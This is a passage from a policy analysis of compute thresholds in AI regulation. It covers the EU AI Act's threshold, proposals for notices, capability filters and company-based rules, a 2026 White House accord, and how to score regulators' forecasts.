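The main objection is that a model's legal status would depend on what other companies do. Training Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so its release in February 2025 would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released seven months earlier at about 3.8 × 10^25, would have dropped out of scope even though Meta had not changed it. Anyone could still download the model, and any danger it posed would have been the same.

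Erben and colleagues add that developers would find it hard to plan and the leading laboratories could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. A laboratory that announced a run of 10^27 FLOP would exempt all new models below 10^26 FLOP, including its own. If it kept the run secret, the threshold would stay too low. Either way, one wrong number would affect every developer. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the general trend in frontier training compute instead of a single record, which would reduce this problem.

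A regulator could also keep models under the rule once they are covered, until it decides they are harmless. At about 15 models a year, that would add roughly 60 from 2025 to 2028, compared with 142 for the fixed threshold of 10^25. However, two models trained with the same compute could have different duties because one came out a year later.

### Raising a fixed threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It must therefore update the threshold but has a good deal of freedom over when. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that Parliament or the Council can block.

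The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but doesn't say in which direction. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, show why the direction is hard to choose. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computing brings smaller companies above it, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, favour raising it to 10^26 FLOP and treat lowering it as a last resort.

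The Commission has moved slowly. In February 2026 it gave low priority to new criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. But in April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). An undated MLex item, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, says the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

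Based on Kumar and Manning's medians, a threshold of 10^26 would cover 53 fewer models than 10^25 at the end of 2026, 70 fewer at the end of 2027, and 84 fewer at the end of 2028. Each year of delay in raising the threshold would therefore leave roughly 14 to 17 more models under the rule that the higher threshold would exclude. At half a person-year per model, they would require seven to nine more staff. Most of the 84-model difference would already exist at the end of 2026, so the Commission would gain a lot from a single late increase.

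The regulator would then have to keep reviewing the threshold, because at 4.6-fold annual growth the compute used in the largest training run slightly more than doubles every six months. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, but they worry that developers would time their releases around predictable reviews. They lean towards a permanent expert body that can reassess the threshold at any time. Such a body would also need staff, and developers would have less warning of changes.

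### A short notice before heavier duties

A regulator can also ask for very little at first. Erben and colleagues propose three notices for each model. The developer would send the first when it commits its chips to a training run, usually at most a few weeks before training starts. In it, the developer would report how many chips it will use, for how long and how efficiently, and basic facts about the model's design. A more detailed notice would follow when training ends, and another when the model is final.

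Training usually takes two to six months, so the regulator would know about most models several months before they were ready. It could then plan from a list of actual projects instead of extrapolating a trend. ECHA did much the same when it asked firms which chemicals they meant to register, and its estimate came within 3% of the total. Developers could notify the regulator earlier, when they plan their data centres, but Erben and colleagues think the developers' compute estimates would still be very uncertain at that stage.

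The larger benefit is that extra models add little to the regulator's workload. Suppose one person takes a week (about 0.02 person-years) to read each notice, and the office then fully assesses only 15 models, at half a person-year each.

| Models above the threshold | Staff to assess all of them | Staff to read every notice and assess 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 26 | 8.5 |
| 119 | 60 | 9.9 |

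If the office gets 119 models instead of the 51 it expected, it needs about 34 more people under the first approach and between one and two more under the second. But the second approach requires the office to choose the right 15 models, and a developer won't know whether the heavier duties apply until it has chosen.

REACH pre-registration shows that notices that are easy to file can attract far too many filings. Firms pre-registered because the notice secured their right to keep selling. An AI notice that grants no such right would give developers less reason to file, and there are far fewer developers who might. If the developers of all 22 models that Epoch considered probably below the EU threshold had sent notices to be safe, reading them would have taken less than half a person-year.

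Continuous training is harder to handle because a developer that keeps updating one model never commits to a single run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring the notice when a developer adopts a plan that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

The AI Act already has part of this design. Christoph describes powers that escalate from requests for documents to evaluations and finally to withdrawing a model from the market. But a developer's heavier duties start at the same threshold as its duty to notify. The developer can argue under Article 52(2) that its model poses no systemic risk, which is hard to show before the model exists.

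### Compute first, then capability

Heim and Koessler would assign the heavier duties according to a model's capabilities. Compute serves as a first filter, and evaluations of the models it selects then determine which safeguards they need. A regulator could require some safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

Under this design, if regulators misjudge how many models will exceed the compute threshold, they will also misjudge how many evaluations are needed, but the error has less effect on how many models face the heaviest duties. If ten models have dangerous capabilities, the main effect on the other models' developers is the cost of testing, whether the threshold catches 50 models or 100. The number of dangerous models is still hard to forecast.

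The filter misses dangerous models that fall below it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. To catch every model that such improvements could make as capable as an unimproved model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the filter would have to be set between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the present EU threshold. This weakens the case for raising the threshold to 10^26, if the Commission were willing to require little of models that exceed the threshold but score poorly in the evaluations.

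Heim and Koessler summarise Hooker (2024) as doubting that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warning that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. They reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribes the existing rules. Their reply is persuasive about the proxy, because a first filter only has to separate models worth testing from the rest, but it is weaker about obsolescence. In 2024, they recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. A year later, Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek-R1 had spent about 20% of its compute on later training, and they recommended counting all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters.

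Regulators can add other checks to catch what the filter misses. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which could reveal false reports as well as distillation. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, though nobody knows that number before release.

### Regulating companies, or naming them

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the rules apply to the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of to each model separately.

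Regulating companies by their spending or revenue, instead of regulating individual models, removes several sources of error. The count no longer depends on whether OpenAI releases two models a year or eight, or on whether o1 and o3 are versions of GPT-4o. A large company also can't escape the rule by distilling a big model into a small one. But the number of companies can be uncertain too, and a spending or revenue test would need updating as the industry grows. The rule would also miss a small company with one dangerous model, the case capability triggers handle best.

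The White House went further and named the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

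A forecast of six companies under this accord has an accuracy ratio of exactly 1, because the accord covers exactly the companies it lists. Those six developed 24 of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list, and the only other American developer on that list was Inflection, with two. But a new developer has no duties under the accord, however large a model it trains, until somebody invites it and it agrees.

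Even a list of six names needs updating. The September accord named xAI, but the December announcement refers instead to its parent company, SpaceX. An AI company could also move its research into a new firm that hasn't signed anything.

Another weakness is that the commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. If it did, it would need a procedure for adding and removing companies, like the one the European Commission uses for gatekeepers. Officials would still have to predict which companies would come next, but they could examine a few candidates one at a time.

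### Publishing a forecast that somebody can check

Whatever triggers a rule, the regulator can forecast a range, state exactly what it is counting and set a date for comparing the forecast with the outcome. BIS's forecast of "between zero and 15" companies had a range and a unit but no date for the comparison. The SEC's forecast for its conflict minerals rule was a single number.

A usable forecast based on Kumar and Manning's figures might read: "We are 90% confident that developers worldwide will have released between 51 and 119 models above 10^25 FLOP by 31 December 2026, counting all versions built on one pre-training run as one model. We will publish the actual number by 1 March 2027." To make a forecast for the EU, the Commission would also have to exclude models that nobody offers there. It could then check the forecast against its own list of models with systemic risk.

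Regulators could publish expected thresholds in the same way. Erben and colleagues suggest non-binding ranges based on the growth of training compute, so that a developer planning a run of several months would know roughly what threshold to expect when the run ends.

A range also needs a score that doesn't reward vagueness, since "between zero and 1,000" would nearly always be right. Statisticians use the interval score, where lower is better. For a 90% range it is:

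score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Suppose one agency forecasts zero to 15 companies and another forecasts four to eight. If six companies file, the first scores 15 and the second scores 4. If ten file, the first still scores 15, but the second scores 44 because its range was too narrow.

A good 90% range should still miss about one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence that the forecasting method is bad. An agency could learn faster by separately forecasting the number of models, companies and notices each year, although the errors in those forecasts would be related. When it changes the threshold, it should also keep the old forecasts and continue counting models above the old threshold. Otherwise the change would make the forecasts impossible to check, as happened with the EU's estimate that its sustainability reporting rules would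 cover 49,000 companies.
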